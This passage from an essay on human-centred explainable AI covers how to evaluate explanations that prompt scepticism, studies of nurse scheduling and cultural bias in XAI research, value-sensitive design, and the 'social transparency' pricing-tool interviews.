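Ehsan and Riedl use the radiology example to ask how anyone would evaluate explanations meant to prompt reflection, or "reasonable skepticism", instead of acceptance. They also ask which tasks call for reflection and which for acceptance, but they don't answer either question.

Counting how often radiologists depart from the list won't do, because someone who ignored it completely would get the best score. Researchers need to know which positions were right and which were wrong, perhaps by asking a panel of specialists to review the cases, or by planting errors in a simulated list so that no patient comes to harm. They can then combine two shares:

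discernment = share of right positions kept + share of wrong positions corrected − 1

A radiologist who accepts everything scores 0, as does one who rejects everything. A perfect judge scores 1. The table gives invented results for 200 scans, of which the system put 180 in the right position and 20 in the wrong one.

| Explanation | Right positions kept | Wrong positions corrected | Positions accepted | Correct decisions | Discernment |
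|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 171 | 8 | 183 | 179 | 0.35 |
| Designed to persuade | 178 | 4 | 194 | 182 | 0.19 |
| Designed to prompt doubt | 167 | 14 | 173 | 181 | 0.63 |

A hospital would choose the persuasive explanation if it measured acceptance, or if it measured correct decisions, since the system is usually right. But the persuasive explanation leaves 16 wrong positions in place, compared with 6 for the sceptical one. If some of those positions belong to trauma patients, the ten extra corrections matter far more than eleven unnecessary changes to the list.

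The same reasoning suggests when to encourage doubt. A check is worthwhile if

chance of an error × harm from the error > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes two minutes, and the hospital treats a delayed brain haemorrhage as equivalent to 1,000 lost minutes and a delayed routine scan as equivalent to 20. Checking a possible haemorrhage with a 1 per cent chance of error saves ten minutes on average, so the check is worthwhile. Checking a routine scan with a 5 per cent chance of error saves only one minute, which is less than the check takes. An administrator, an insurer and a patient would probably disagree about the 1,000 figure. Somebody has to choose it, and value-sensitive design at least makes that choice visible.

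Discernment also doesn't measure reflection. A radiologist may think hard about a case and then agree with the system, or reject its advice on a whim and happen to be right. Researchers could ask radiologists for their reasons, but asking might prompt the reflection, as with the logbooks in reflective design. For a hospital, better decisions are probably more important than reflection.

### Explanations for a nurses' rota

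A recent prototype shows how hard it is to produce useful doubt. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) developed a tool that forecasts a hospital ward's need for care and its staff absences over the next 30 days, then suggests changes to the nurses' shifts to reduce a penalty score. The score rises with staff shortages, surpluses and broken scheduling rules. The tool explains each suggestion by showing which part of the penalty it would reduce most, for example "reduction of overstaffing", so the explanation reflects the method faithfully but only in part.

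In a modest co-design step, the researchers held a session with an experienced shift planner and then grouped the hourly forecasts into early, late and night shifts. They then tested the prototype with 16 hospital staff (12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses). Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and thought aloud while they accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without.

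Most of those who engaged with the explanations found them useful, and several said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. But their behaviour hardly changed. On average, they accepted 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.75 out of 7 with explanations and 5.69 without.

The explanations did change where people looked. The median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8 to 23.7 per cent, while the median share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2 to 63.5 per cent. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that people read the explanation instead of checking the plan and took it as reassurance, which would be the opposite of reasonable scepticism. But extra text is bound to take some attention, and the researchers found no reliable change in the total time spent on the plan. They also didn't establish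 which suggestions were good, so it is unclear whether accepting four and a half out of six was wise.

One version of the prototype's forecasts also had a shaded band around each line, which was wider where the forecast was less certain. Confidence fell from 5.00 without the bands to 3.94 with them. Many people looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width, even with a note explaining how to read it. Confidence was also unrelated to how well they answered questions about the forecasts. The bands seem to have made people less sure of themselves without helping them see which days were harder to predict.

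One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another suggested scheduling spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend putting such suggestions in the display. They also recommend designing for trust that matches the system's reliability, rather than for as much trust as possible. Ehsan and Riedl wanted something similar for the radiologists.

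In the conversations, participants also expressed values that a shaded band could not address. They wanted the tool to take account of colleagues' wishes about when to work, and one worried that the personnel department might use the tool's efficient rotas to justify cutting jobs. Rollwagen and colleagues cite focus groups by Renggli and colleagues (2025), in which 38 per cent of 21 nurses and supervisors had concerns about the reliability of AI and the loss of human oversight. They also cite a before-and-after study by Shia and colleagues (2026), who introduced an automatic scheduler for 156 nurses. Scheduling took less time and produced fewer errors. Nurses who engaged more with the explanations were more satisfied, but this may only mean that nurses who liked the system were more willing to read about it.

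### Whose values win?

Once a team has collected everyone's values, it still has to choose between them, and critics object that value-sensitive design offers no method for doing so. Some philosophers add that, without a commitment to an ethical theory, it gives designers no way to tell moral values from preferences, so an insurer's wish for cheaper scans and a patient's wish to survive would both count as values.

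Friedman and colleagues offer a procedure called "value dams and flows". The team first removes any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly objects to (a dam), then favours the remaining options that many people like (the flows). Researchers have set the threshold for a dam at about 7 to 10 per cent of stakeholders, but the right figure is an open question. In one project, researchers showed patients with heart implants several ways to keep the devices secure, including a password tattooed in ink visible only under ultraviolet light. They then used the procedure to eliminate the options patients found objectionable.

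This works well when the people voting are the people at risk. It is less convincing in the radiology example, because the result depends largely on whom the team invites to vote. Suppose the team surveys 30 radiologists, eight administrators and two insurers, with a threshold of 10 per cent. Any four radiologists can veto a plan to send their individual records to managers, but the two insurers cannot veto anything on their own. Four administrators can block the button for moving urgent cases up the list, even if it would save lives, and the patients have no vote.

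Many conflicts between values don't require designers to choose a side. Friedman and colleagues advise treating a conflict as a constraint on the design. The hospital could give insurers the reasons for the order of the list without giving anyone the names of radiologists who departed from it. Sometimes part of the solution is a policy. When a software company built a system for sharing knowledge, some staff worried about their reputations, so the designers considered anonymous posts together with rules on how contributions would count in annual reviews.

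Some conflicts remain. If radiologists spend more time checking, they will finish fewer reports. The hospital could publicly commit to putting patients' safety above speed, as UrbanSim's team committed to fairness, accountability and democracy. That would settle whose values take priority, but through the hospital's decision rather than the design method. This is reasonable, since no method can replace a moral argument, but a team shouldn't claim that its design is ethical just because it followed the steps.

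Alan Borning, who helped to develop value-sensitive design, made a related criticism with Michael Muller in 2012. They thought its supporters overclaimed, especially about universal values, and should make it clearer whose views they were presenting. Le Dantec and colleagues had objected in 2009 that researchers who start from a ready-made list of values may overlook the ones people actually hold. Friedman and colleagues concede part of this in their 2017 survey. They warn that such lists are incomplete and open to misuse, recommend also asking stakeholders what they value, and follow Borning and Muller in urging researchers to disclose their own backgrounds.

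### Participation for show, and the price of the real thing

Consulting stakeholders creates another risk, which Mona Sloane and colleagues call "participation-washing". A company can take up participants' time with a workshop, build what it had already planned, and then claim that users helped to design the product.

Friedman and colleagues recognise that people with little power need real opportunities to contribute, with as little risk to themselves as possible. A junior radiologist is unlikely to criticise the system in front of the department head who bought it, so the team might hold separate sessions. Friedman and colleagues also recommend advocates for people who can't take part. These precautions help participants contribute more honestly, but they don't oblige anyone to act on what participants say. A more demanding test is whether participants could have changed something that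 mattered to the people in charge, including whether to have the system at all.

By that test, the nurse-scheduling project involved little participation. A planner influenced how the tool grouped its forecasts, but nobody asked the nurses whether they wanted their shifts optimised. Rollwagen and colleagues acknowledge this and call participatory design with affected nurses a precondition for responsible use. But even a nurse who helped design every screen could not stop the personnel department from using the results to cut jobs, unless the hospital had agreed beforehand not to.

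Ehsan and Riedl concede that such agreements are hard to get. Researchers have to work with a community, such as radiologists, on the community's terms and timetable, which takes money and time and may delay publications. They need support at several levels of an organisation. They also need colleagues with deep knowledge of at least two fields, who are scarcer than specialists in one.

The need for support is the most awkward of these, because it gives managers a veto over research that is supposed to question their power. The hospitals that agree to take part probably have the least to fear from it. Friedman and colleagues' motto for value-sensitive design is "progress, not perfection", and a team can start with a deck of cards and a few interviews. The slow approach may also be cheaper than it looks, since the firewall company had already paid for an accurate system that its analysts hardly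 used. But a team that can't get permission to speak to the radiologists should not present its guesses as the radiologists' values.

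## People missing from research on explainable AI

It is harder to notice who is missing from a whole field of research than from a single design project. A team designing for a hospital can check the staff list to see which radiologists it failed to consult. In explainable AI research, each group tests its explanations on the people it can reach, which is reasonable for one experiment, and the gap appears only when someone looks at the samples from many studies together.

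Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, did the adding up. The two philosophers, who work in Utrecht and Johannesburg, searched three databases in July 2022 for studies that had asked people about AI explanations. They kept 206 papers, leaving out anything not in English and any study with five participants or fewer. The papers could date from 2012 onwards, but 195 of them appeared in 2019 or later. Peters and Carman put four questions to this collection:

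- Do the researchers show any awareness that cultural differences might limit how widely their results apply?
- Where do the participants come from?
- Do the researchers confine their conclusions to the people they studied?
- Do the studies with broader conclusions have more diverse samples?

Peters and Carman found no sign in 193 papers (93.7 per cent) that the researchers had considered culture. Ninety-nine papers did not give the participants' country or region. Of the 107 that did, 87 (81.3 per cent) sampled only people from countries that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). About 12 per cent of the world's population lives in such countries. Fifty-three papers had American participants, four had Indian ones, and one mentioned Africa without naming a country. Earlier reviews found WEIRD-only samples in 73 to 75 per cent of papers on human-computer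 and human-robot interaction, so the problem may be somewhat worse in XAI.

Seventy-five of the 107 papers (70.1 per cent) contained at least one conclusion about people or users in general. If researchers had drawn broad conclusions because they had broad samples, the papers with mixed samples should be the most likely to contain such conclusions.

| Sample | Papers | Papers with a broad conclusion |
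|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD | 87 | 63 (72%) |
| Mixed | 11 | 7 (64%) |
| Only non-WEIRD | 9 | 5 (56%) |

They don't, and Peters and Carman found no statistically significant link between the diversity of a sample and the breadth of the conclusions.

Peters and Carman counted a paper as drawing a broad conclusion if it contained even one unqualified sentence, however careful the rest was. A paper that reported what users "are" more interested in was counted, and their corrected version changes the verb to "were". The 70 per cent therefore partly measures how scientists write. Peters and Carman grant that a broad conclusion may well be true, but they object that the researchers gave no reason for thinking that culture made no difference. The 93.7 per cent supports that objection.

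Most reviewers of the literature also overlooked the problem. Of 34 reviews of XAI user studies, 28 did not mention cultural differences and 32 did not comment on WEIRD samples. One warned against overgeneralising, but Peters and Carman found that it overgeneralised too. They also quote a 2019 review in which Tim Miller, who had earlier warned that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves, describes what "people" expect of an explanation without specifying which people.

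### Explaining by inner states or by circumstances

A narrow sample matters only if other people would respond differently. Peters and Carman expect that they would, mainly because of findings from psychology. One observer might explain a bank robbery by the robber's greed, and another by his debts and the loss of his job. In several experiments, American participants tended to prefer explanations based on something within the person, such as greed, while participants in India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China tended to prefer ones based on circumstances, such as social norms and economic hardship. Peters and Carman call the first kind of explanation internalist and the second externalist. They associate internalist explanations with individualist cultures, where people tend to see themselves as separate from others, and externalist ones with collectivist cultures, where people tend to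 see themselves as connected to others.

By Peters and Carman's count, 183 of the 206 papers tested internalist explanations, which describe what goes on inside the model. Only seven considered externalist explanations, which cite such things as social rules or the setting. To show the difference, Peters and Carman rewrote some real examples. When a user asks why the program Wiski recommended an exercise, it displays "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!" Their externalist alternative is "In most Wiski users with your current level, this level matched that exercise!"

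Peters and Carman say they had no data on whether people from different cultures would respond differently to such pairs. None of the 206 papers had tested this.

A test with this pair would also be hard to interpret, because the alternative both drops the word "thinks" and adds evidence about other users. If Korean learners preferred it, they might just like the evidence, and American learners might too. Researchers would need versions that changed the wording and the evidence separately.

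The step from explaining people to explaining models is even shakier. Peters and Carman count a feature-importance chart as internalist because it is supposed to show the factors inside the model's decision. But if a human clerk had turned down the woman whose bank refused her a loan, "because her balance was low" would be an explanation from circumstances, and "because he's a cautious man" would be one from character. A SHAP chart that attributes the refusal to her balance looks more like the first. The psychological findings fit explanations with words such as "thinks" and "is confident" much better than they fit charts.

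Cultural differences in how people explain behaviour might also affect which *Frogger* rationales they prefer. The focused-view rationale explained the frog's action by its circumstances, pointing to the cars around it, while the complete-view rationale, which participants preferred, gave an aim. Researchers could repeat the comparison in Seoul or Riyadh, but they would first have to match the two styles in length and detail, which also differed.

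Peters and Carman list other cultural differences that might matter for explainable AI. In one experiment, Malaysian participants preferred more detailed explanations of unclear situations while Americans preferred simpler ones, so the advice to keep explanations simple may not suit everyone. East Asian participants tended to prefer indirect advice, such as "water may help a headache" rather than "drink water". In a study of virtual agents with participants from eight countries, people from non-WEIRD countries focused more on the agent being artificial, while people from WEIRD countries focused more on how human it seemed. If that holds generally, rationales that sound human could appeal mainly to people similar to those who tested them.

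More recent cross-cultural work is related to the question but does not address it directly. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) is about what people want from AI in general, and draws on comparisons of what people want from robots in South Korea, Turkey and the United States, and in German and Arab communities. People's preferences about robots are weak evidence of which of the two Wiski sentences they would find more useful.

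### From a missing sample to a harmed user

The lack of experiments on Kenyans would harm them only if they responded differently from the people who were tested, designers built products on those experiments, Kenyans used the products, and the difference made them worse off. Peters and Carman's count shows that the samples are narrow, and the psychology gives some reason to expect Kenyans to respond differently, but the other conditions are conjecture.

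A small calculation shows how much depends on the difference. Suppose that an explanation reduces people's mistakes by 4 percentage points in WEIRD countries and increases them by 3 points everywhere else (the figures are invented). An experiment with 95 per cent WEIRD participants would find an average improvement:

0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 3 = 3.65 points

If the whole world used the system, the average effect would be harmful:

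0.12 × 4 − 0.88 × 3 = −2.16 points

But if the explanation reduced mistakes by 4 points in both groups, the lopsided experiment would give the right answer. Researchers can't tell which case applies from who took part, so they have to measure the effect in each group.

Peters and Carman worry that people in collectivist cultures may find explanations unsatisfying and less trustworthy. That isn't obviously harmful to them. In the experiments on apartments, loans and robots, people often got into trouble because an explanation satisfied them. A farmer who finds the reasons for an AI's advice strange may ask a neighbour, which could save her crop.

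If explanations add as little to the AI's advice as Haag's review found, the people researchers haven't studied have not missed much, but they lack knowledge of the risks. A few online experiments show roughly how often text explanations lead inexperienced participants to a wrong answer. Researchers can't assume the same rate for a clinic where the nearest specialist is a day's travel away and the staff have more reason to rely on the AI.

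### The trouble with the word WEIRD

A company that took the cultural argument too literally might give every user in India an explanation based on social roles. A programmer in Bengaluru might reasonably find this insulting, since she may have more in common with a programmer in Seattle than with a health worker in a nearby village.

Peters and Carman acknowledge that the WEIRD and non-WEIRD categories risk stereotyping people and that both groups are varied. They also acknowledge using participants' countries as a stand-in for culture, because the papers rarely gave anything better. They suggest asking each participant about nationality, ethnic background, country of residence and language at home, along with a few questions on individualism from an established questionnaire. Researchers could then use a regression to test which of these predicts how people respond to an explanation. It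 may be that none of them predicts much. Personality had also looked like a promising basis for tailoring explanations, but Nimmo and colleagues measured it and found that it predicted little.

Because the WEIRD label depends on country, it also hides which groups within rich countries are missing. An experiment on Harvard undergraduates and one on homeless teenagers in Seattle would both count as WEIRD. Counting participants by income, disability or schooling would reveal other gaps, and a field could recruit from more countries while still testing only students.

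Some of the remedies are easy. Many people in WEIRD countries grew up elsewhere or have parents who did, so researchers can widen their samples by recruiting locally. Sixty of the 206 papers recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, where about 80 per cent of workers are American, according to research that Peters and Carman cite. They recommend Prolific, a rival service that only 19 papers used, or LabintheWild, which was designed to reach beyond WEIRD participants. Both require an internet connection, so researchers still have to meet people without computers in person to study them.

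### XAI in the Global South

*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) uses "Global South" to mean Africa, southern and south-eastern Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean, though it acknowledges that the term has limits. This definition covers only part of the non-WEIRD world. An experiment in Shanghai, for example, counts as non-WEIRD but does not increase the Global South's representation in research.

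*Making AI Explainable in the Global South*, a 2022 systematic review by Okolo and colleagues, found just three papers that dealt with communities in the Global South or included people from them, according to Peters and Carman. Peters and Carman's own collection has four papers with Indian participants and two with Brazilian participants, so the two reviews must have counted differently. That would make sense, because an online experiment with a handful of Indian crowd workers reveals little about any community in India.

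Fieldwork has begun to include people missing from this research. *Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI* (2023) cites a study of how community health workers in rural India perceive explainable AI. The study's title begins "If it is easy to understand then it will have value". It is sensible to want explanations that are easy to understand, but a plausible explanation can meet that wish while misrepresenting how the system works. Health workers will ignore a chart they can't follow, but they may treat the wrong illness if a wrong explanation is easy to follow. Fieldwork therefore has to find out what people do with an explanation as well as whether they like it.

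Doing research in the Global South does not guarantee that researchers will consider the users. In *Making Power Explicable in AI*, Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025) quote a small study by Okolo and Lin (2024) of 12 practitioners who worked on "AI for social good" projects in the region. Many of those who used XAI methods said they did so mainly to help get their papers published. Okolo and Lin blame the incentives of machine-learning research, which reward a model's performance over users' understanding.

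Knowledge about the AI systems themselves is also scarce, and a community can hardly judge an explanation of a system that nobody has checked. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* draws on six projects to argue that assessment in the Global South lags behind deployment. The paper defines an audit strictly, as an independent assessment of a specific system with documented findings. Only three of the six projects meet that definition, and only one of those three is public.

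### Who is on the team

Researchers can also leave people out of the teams that design explanations. In The Gradient, Ehsan borrows design shorthand to distinguish "T-shaped" people, who have broad interests and deep knowledge of one field, from "Π-shaped" people, who have deep knowledge of two and can translate between them. He wants more Π-shaped people, and he wants teams to stop treating psychologists, anthropologists and policy experts as "second-class citizens". Computer scientists often expect such colleagues to learn to code, and Ehsan thinks they should read those colleagues' work in return.

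Work by Jin and colleagues shows what expertise in a second field can add to XAI research. Jin, who has a medical degree as well as experience in XAI, worked with neurosurgeons on a system that grades brain tumours from scans. The system explained its grades with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the model most. Heat maps are easy enough to read on a photograph of a bee, but the neurosurgeons found them baffling on a scan. One tried to work out whether the coloured patch marked dead tissue, a sign doctors use to grade tumours, then noticed that an area with more dead tissue had no colour at all. "The color maps were just pretty, but they didn't explain anything," the surgeon concluded.

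It takes some medical knowledge to see why that complaint is devastating and not just a request for a better legend. Still, an engineer with no medical training could have heard it by interviewing the same surgeon. Ehsan bases his advice on cases like this and on his own experience of training in both philosophy and engineering. He doesn't compare mixed teams with ordinary ones.

Ehsan also asks for demographic diversity, which he calls both right and an efficient way to make meaningful products. An interdisciplinary team can lack it. A psychologist, a lawyer and an engineer who grew up on the same street in Zurich would share one view of what it is like to be refused a loan. Ehsan's claim about efficiency may be true, but he offers no evidence for it, and his claim that diversity is right doesn't depend on its being efficient. He also warns that no amount of reflective HCXAI will help in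 a company with the wrong incentives.

### Workers behind the system

Explanations of AI systems leave out some of the people the systems could not run without. Elizabeth Anne Watkins, an organisational sociologist who has helped to organise the HCXAI workshops, studies the often invisible work that people do to keep an algorithmic system going. Her biography in the 2022 proposal *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* calls this work "articulation labor".

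In the radiology example, somebody has to notice that a scan has arrived without a label, ring the ward to ask whose it is, and tell the radiologists when the list has frozen. An explanation of why a scan is in ninth place would not include any of this work. If a clerk moves misplaced scans every morning without telling the radiologists, they will think the software is better than it is until the clerk is away.

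Other people contribute long before the system reaches a hospital. Sixty players explained their moves aloud while playing *Frogger*, providing the sentences used to train the second network to give reasons. When a participant felt that the robot was thinking ahead, that impression came partly from the players' words.

An explanation can't credit everybody, and most users wouldn't read the list. A reasonable rule would be to mention hidden work when it affects the user's decision. A radiologist deciding whether to trust the order should know that a clerk corrected it by hand this morning. She doesn't need to know who labelled the training scans, but a regulator asking whether those people were paid fairly, or knew what they were looking at, does.

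### Power as a diagnosis

Jin and colleagues think all these absences have a common cause. They draw on feminist epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people's social position affects what they can know and whose knowledge others take seriously. They see the failures of XAI as symptoms of an imbalance of power, in which the people who decide how to build AI do not represent the public or the communities it affects most, and no one can keep them in check.

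The critique starts from the question "explain to whom?" and cites a 2020 study by Bhatt and colleagues, who found that most explanations in use went to machine-learning engineers for debugging, not to the people the model affected. The methods are also narrow. In a review of 312 papers that proposed an XAI technique, the three most common of 14 forms of explanation all belonged to the family of heat maps and feature weights, which had confused the neurosurgeons.

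Evaluations can also leave out users. Researchers often score an explanation by how far it overlaps with the one a human would give. Jin and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a bee partly by its legs and partly by the flowers around it. A vague heat map scores 0.4 for overlap. Adding a clear statement that the model is looking at the legs and the flowers doesn't change the score, because a human wouldn't cite the flowers. But only the clear version lets a user see that the model is relying on something irrelevant, and the score doesn't measure that benefit.

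Jin and colleagues hold that XAI should put non-technical people first, and they give three reasons:

1. People mostly need explanations in settings such as hospitals, courts and banks, where the users are not engineers.
2. Technical experts are more likely to have a conflict of interest, because they belong to the sector that explanations are supposed to hold to account.
3. Explanations that only experts can read shut everyone else out, which Jin and colleagues consider an epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for a wrong done to someone as a knower.

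If only a bank's engineers can read the explanations of its loan model, the bank has a serious conflict of interest, because it is checking its own model. But putting engineers second could also hurt the public. An engineer who notices that a model treats 38-year-olds strangely can fix it for thousands of applicants, most of whom would never have asked for an explanation. Outside inspectors with technical training would avoid the conflict of interest and could still use expert tools.

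Convenience and pressure to publish, rather than power, could explain why research on explainable AI leaves some people out. Heat maps are easy to make, engineers are easy to reach, and crowd workers answer within the hour. The 12 practitioners in the Global South blamed the need to publish. All of this could be called power, since somebody decides what journals accept, but a definition that broad no longer helps identify a remedy.

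The two explanations lead to different predictions. Criticism should be enough to change what researchers do if they neglected users out of ignorance or habit, but if powerful interests stood in the way, it should achieve little until someone changed who controls the money and the journals. The evidence since 2017 is mixed. Miller and colleagues complained that year that few XAI researchers tested their methods on people, and nearly all the user studies in Peters and Carman's collection came out from 2019 onwards. Researchers had apparently started to test explanations on people without any great shift in power. But they mostly tested them on Westerners, and the people they left out might have objected sooner if they had had more influence.

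Jin and colleagues' recommendations are useful whichever diagnosis is right. They want developers to ask "for whom?" and "who can be put at risk?" at each design choice, and researchers to put as much effort into finding an algorithm's limitations as into measuring its performance. They compare ethics to a car's brakes, which nobody regards as a sacrifice of engine power. Reviewers could check whether researchers followed the advice about limitations by looking at how much of a paper deals with them. Asking who is at risk is easier to fake, since a team can name "patients" and leave the design unchanged.

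### Does human-centred XAI escape the criticism?

The workshops at the CHI conference are the closest thing HCXAI has to an open forum. In their proposal for the first, in 2021, Ehsan and colleagues asked who needs explanations, why, and in which settings. They specifically invited people from the Global South and others whose views the field tends to miss. They expected about 30 participants, but more than 100 came, from over 14 countries. The organisers accepted 24 of the more than 50 papers submitted.

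In their 2022 workshop proposal, the organisers asked sharper questions about how companies might use explanations as weapons, how to stop "ethics washing" (talk about ethics that is only for show), how power works in XAI, and which issues in the Global South affect the field. One paper, *Grounding Explainability Within the Context of Global South in XAI* (Singh, Slupczynski and colleagues, 2022), came from researchers in Delhi, Aachen and Sydney. The first two workshops together drew more than 220 people from over 18 countries. In 2023 the organisers also invited short videos and suggested imagining a world in which the Global South had developed most AI.

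The organisers held the workshops online, partly to spare people the cost of travel and visas. They reported strong attendance from the Global South but gave no figures for it. The count of 18 countries doesn't show how many participants came from each.

The workshop's timetable shows how an open event can still favour people who already attend. In 2021 the sessions ran in the morning on the US East Coast, which is early evening in India. The tentative schedule for 2022 moved them to 1 to 5 p.m., which is 10:30 p.m. to 2:30 a.m. in Delhi. The change was based on the preferences of previous participants, so people who had found the first workshop hard to attend had less say in it.

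The organisers came from varied disciplines, and included a professor of robot psychology and a lawyer in 2021 and the sociologist Watkins in 2022. They were much less varied geographically. All eight worked in the United States or Europe in 2021, and in the United States, Canada or Europe in 2022. (Where they worked doesn't necessarily reflect where they came from, and Ehsan's own research covers AI ethics in the Global South.) For the fifth workshop, Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues (2025) put participation in civic AI on the agenda in *New Frontiers of Human-centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*. They also aimed to represent issues from the Global South better that year, which suggests that they thought four years of invitations had not been enough. Five of the eight organisers in 2025 had also run the 2022 workshop.

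HCXAI shares this problem with a neighbouring field, the study of computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW). *Fostering Latin American-Centric CSCW Research and Practice* (Griggio, Castro and colleagues, 2024) describes CSCW as mostly the product of research in North America and Western Europe. The field's main conference met in the Global South for the first time in 2024, in Costa Rica. Saiph Savage, a co-author of the paper, joined the organisers of the 2025 HCXAI workshop.

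The experiments have the same weakness. The full title of *The Who in XAI* refers to how AI background shapes perceptions of explanations, but doesn't mention that every participant was 25 or younger. Peters and Carman would probably have marked the title as too broad. The first *Frogger* study collected remarks from players on three continents, but there were only 12 players. The longer examples come from the firewall company and the large American hospital, both well-funded workplaces that could afford to host researchers.

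These omissions don't refute the reflective approach. Researchers who look for people they have neglected should expect to find some in their own work, and Ehsan predicted that he would have blind spots. It would be a problem if reflection never changed whom researchers sampled. Critics can check this by repeating Peters and Carman's count on HCXAI papers alone and seeing whether the result is better than the 81 per cent for the field.

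The approach can also help the people its experiments left out. The record that Ehsan built for the firewall analysts shows what their colleagues decided, not how the model works, which is close to what Peters and Carman call an externalist explanation. It is unclear whether the record would work as well elsewhere. In a workplace where junior staff seldom contradict their seniors, an analyst who sees that three managers accepted a recommendation might feel less free to reject it.

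## Explanations that include people, organisations and known weaknesses

Reflective HCXAI researchers have developed social transparency further than the other alternatives they have produced. The term comes from *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021), and it means showing users which colleagues did what with an AI system's earlier recommendations, when and why. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues were following Agre's advice to build something around whatever a field has neglected, and they argued that XAI had neglected the other people who use the system.

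In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl imagine a software seller called Aziz, whose AI tool recommends a price for a client. The tool lists the main factors behind the price, such as his sales quota, the costs and what other clients pay. Aziz sees nothing wrong with them and makes the offer, but the client finds it too expensive and walks out. If the tool had also shown that more than 65 per cent of his colleagues had rejected its price, and that Jess, a director, had sold the product at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic, Aziz would have had a reason to offer a lower price. No explanation of the model could have given him that reason if the developers had trained it before the pandemic.

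Jess's comment is more useful than the percentage because it gives a reason, and Aziz can check whether that reason applies to his client. Sellers might reject high prices because low ones are easier to sell, so the 65 per cent could reflect their bonuses as much as the tool's mistakes.

Ehsan and colleagues define an explanation broadly, as an answer to a why-question. Jess's comment fits this definition because it tells Aziz why the tool's price might be wrong, which may be all that matters to a seller. Only the list of factors tells him why the tool chose that price, so one could object that the comment doesn't explain the AI at all. A refused loan applicant who wants to know how the bank's model works would learn little from hearing that most clerks agreed with it.

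### Twenty-nine interviews about an imaginary tool

Ehsan and colleagues designed the record with 21 people from eight technology companies, who sketched what they would want to know about other users of an AI system. The researchers turned the sketches into a mock-up of a pricing tool and showed it to 29 people from six companies. Fewer than ten of them were sellers, and most of the others worked in cybersecurity or healthcare as designers, data scientists or security analysts. All 29 had used, designed or developed AI systems.

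In video interviews of about an hour, each participant played a seller of security software. They first saw the AI's recommended price of $100 and the factors behind it, then named their own price and rated their confidence in it out of ten. The interviewer then showed them a summary of what teammates had done, followed by three colleagues' records, one at a time. Each record gave the colleague's name, photograph and job title, the date, whether they had accepted the AI's price, whether the client had bought, and a comment on the reasons. Finally, the participant named a new price.

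The average price fell from $110.70 to $73.80, and 26 of the 29 participants lowered their price. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3. Several participants said they now trusted the AI less and themselves more.

Nobody can tell whether the new prices were better, because the imaginary client had no budget. A seller who wants to make money has to consider

expected profit = (price − cost) × chance of a sale

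Suppose the software costs $60 to supply, and the client has a 40 per cent chance of accepting $100 and a 90 per cent chance of accepting $74. The average profit is $16 at the higher price and $12.60 at the lower one. A seller who offers the lower price closes more than twice as many deals but makes less money, though the company may accept the lower profit to keep its clients.

The mock-up also gave participants good reasons to offer a discount, so it is not surprising that they went lower. To find out whether the record itself made a difference, the researchers would have needed a second group who got the same facts in another form, such as a short memo about the pandemic. Ehsan and colleagues say they did not design the interviews to measure an effect, and they describe their findings as "formative instead of evaluative".

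The interviews are better evidence of what people lack at work than praise for a mock-up, because they show that some people had built or joined their own versions of social transparency before any researcher suggested it. Some cybersecurity teams already tracked past decisions by hand, and one kept a timeline of false alarms. Analysts said newcomers pass every alert to their superiors for fear of missing a real attack. An interviewee who worked with cancer specialists compared the record to a "tumour board", a meeting where doctors discuss difficult cases.

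Participants also used the record to learn their employer's unwritten rules. From Jess's discount, they concluded that the company would accept a loss to keep a customer, and that a junior seller might get away with one too. One analyst said that people feel safer contesting the AI if at least one colleague has done the same, because this "distributes the risk". That could protect people who are wrong to contest the AI as much as those who are right.

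### Copying colleagues and being watched by them

The interviewees' main worry about bias was groupthink. A majority is good evidence only if its members made up their own minds. Suppose 21 sellers each have a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly whether a price is too high. If they all judge independently, the majority will be right about 83 per cent of the time. If only the first three judge independently and the other 18 copy the majority of those three, the overall majority will be right only 65 per cent of the time. Yet the screen would show a vote of at least 20 to 1, which looks more convincing than the closer vote that independent judgements would usually produce.

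A company could reduce copying by having sellers enter their own price before seeing the record. In the experiments on apartment prices, people who first wrote down their own estimates were better at correcting the model's mistakes. Ehsan and colleagues also had participants do this, but to measure the change in price, not as part of the design.

Senior staff could have even more influence than a majority. Several interviewees said they would give more weight to a more senior colleague, and one said that the director's discount gave them permission to offer a discount too. This is useful if the director knows the client well, but directors can also make poor decisions, which everyone could then copy from the record.

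Hiding colleagues' names would help with both bias and privacy. Participants ranked the four parts of the record, putting what colleagues did first (an average rank of 1.90) and why they did it a close second (1.97), well ahead of who they were (3.03) and when it happened (3.10). The top two parts can be shown without names, but some participants wanted names so that they could call the colleague and learn more. Most salespeople were happy to show everything, while many people from healthcare and government services had concerns. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that the design should fit each workplace's values, and some interviewees wanted each team to decide for itself.

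A manager could also use a list of every time an employee overruled the AI, with the reason, to discipline that employee. One security analyst called this the "dark side" of the idea. The analyst's own company tried to focus on the problem instead of the person, but the analyst doubted that every employer would.

Surveillance would also make the record less informative. One interviewee remarked that "people are black boxes too", and a seller who knows that managers read the comments may write "long-standing client" when the real reason was that the quarter was about to end. The comment would be plausible but not faithful to the actual reason, a weakness that critics also find in machine-generated rationales.

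This approach also depends on people writing comments, and the person who writes one is rarely the one who benefits from it. An interviewee who worked with oncologists said the oncologists had too little time to give a system feedback. If enough people did contribute, readers would face hundreds of comments instead of three. Once developers update the model, old rejections may concern faults it no longer has, so Ehsan and colleagues recommend marking which decisions came before a change.

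### Mapping the gap at a technology company

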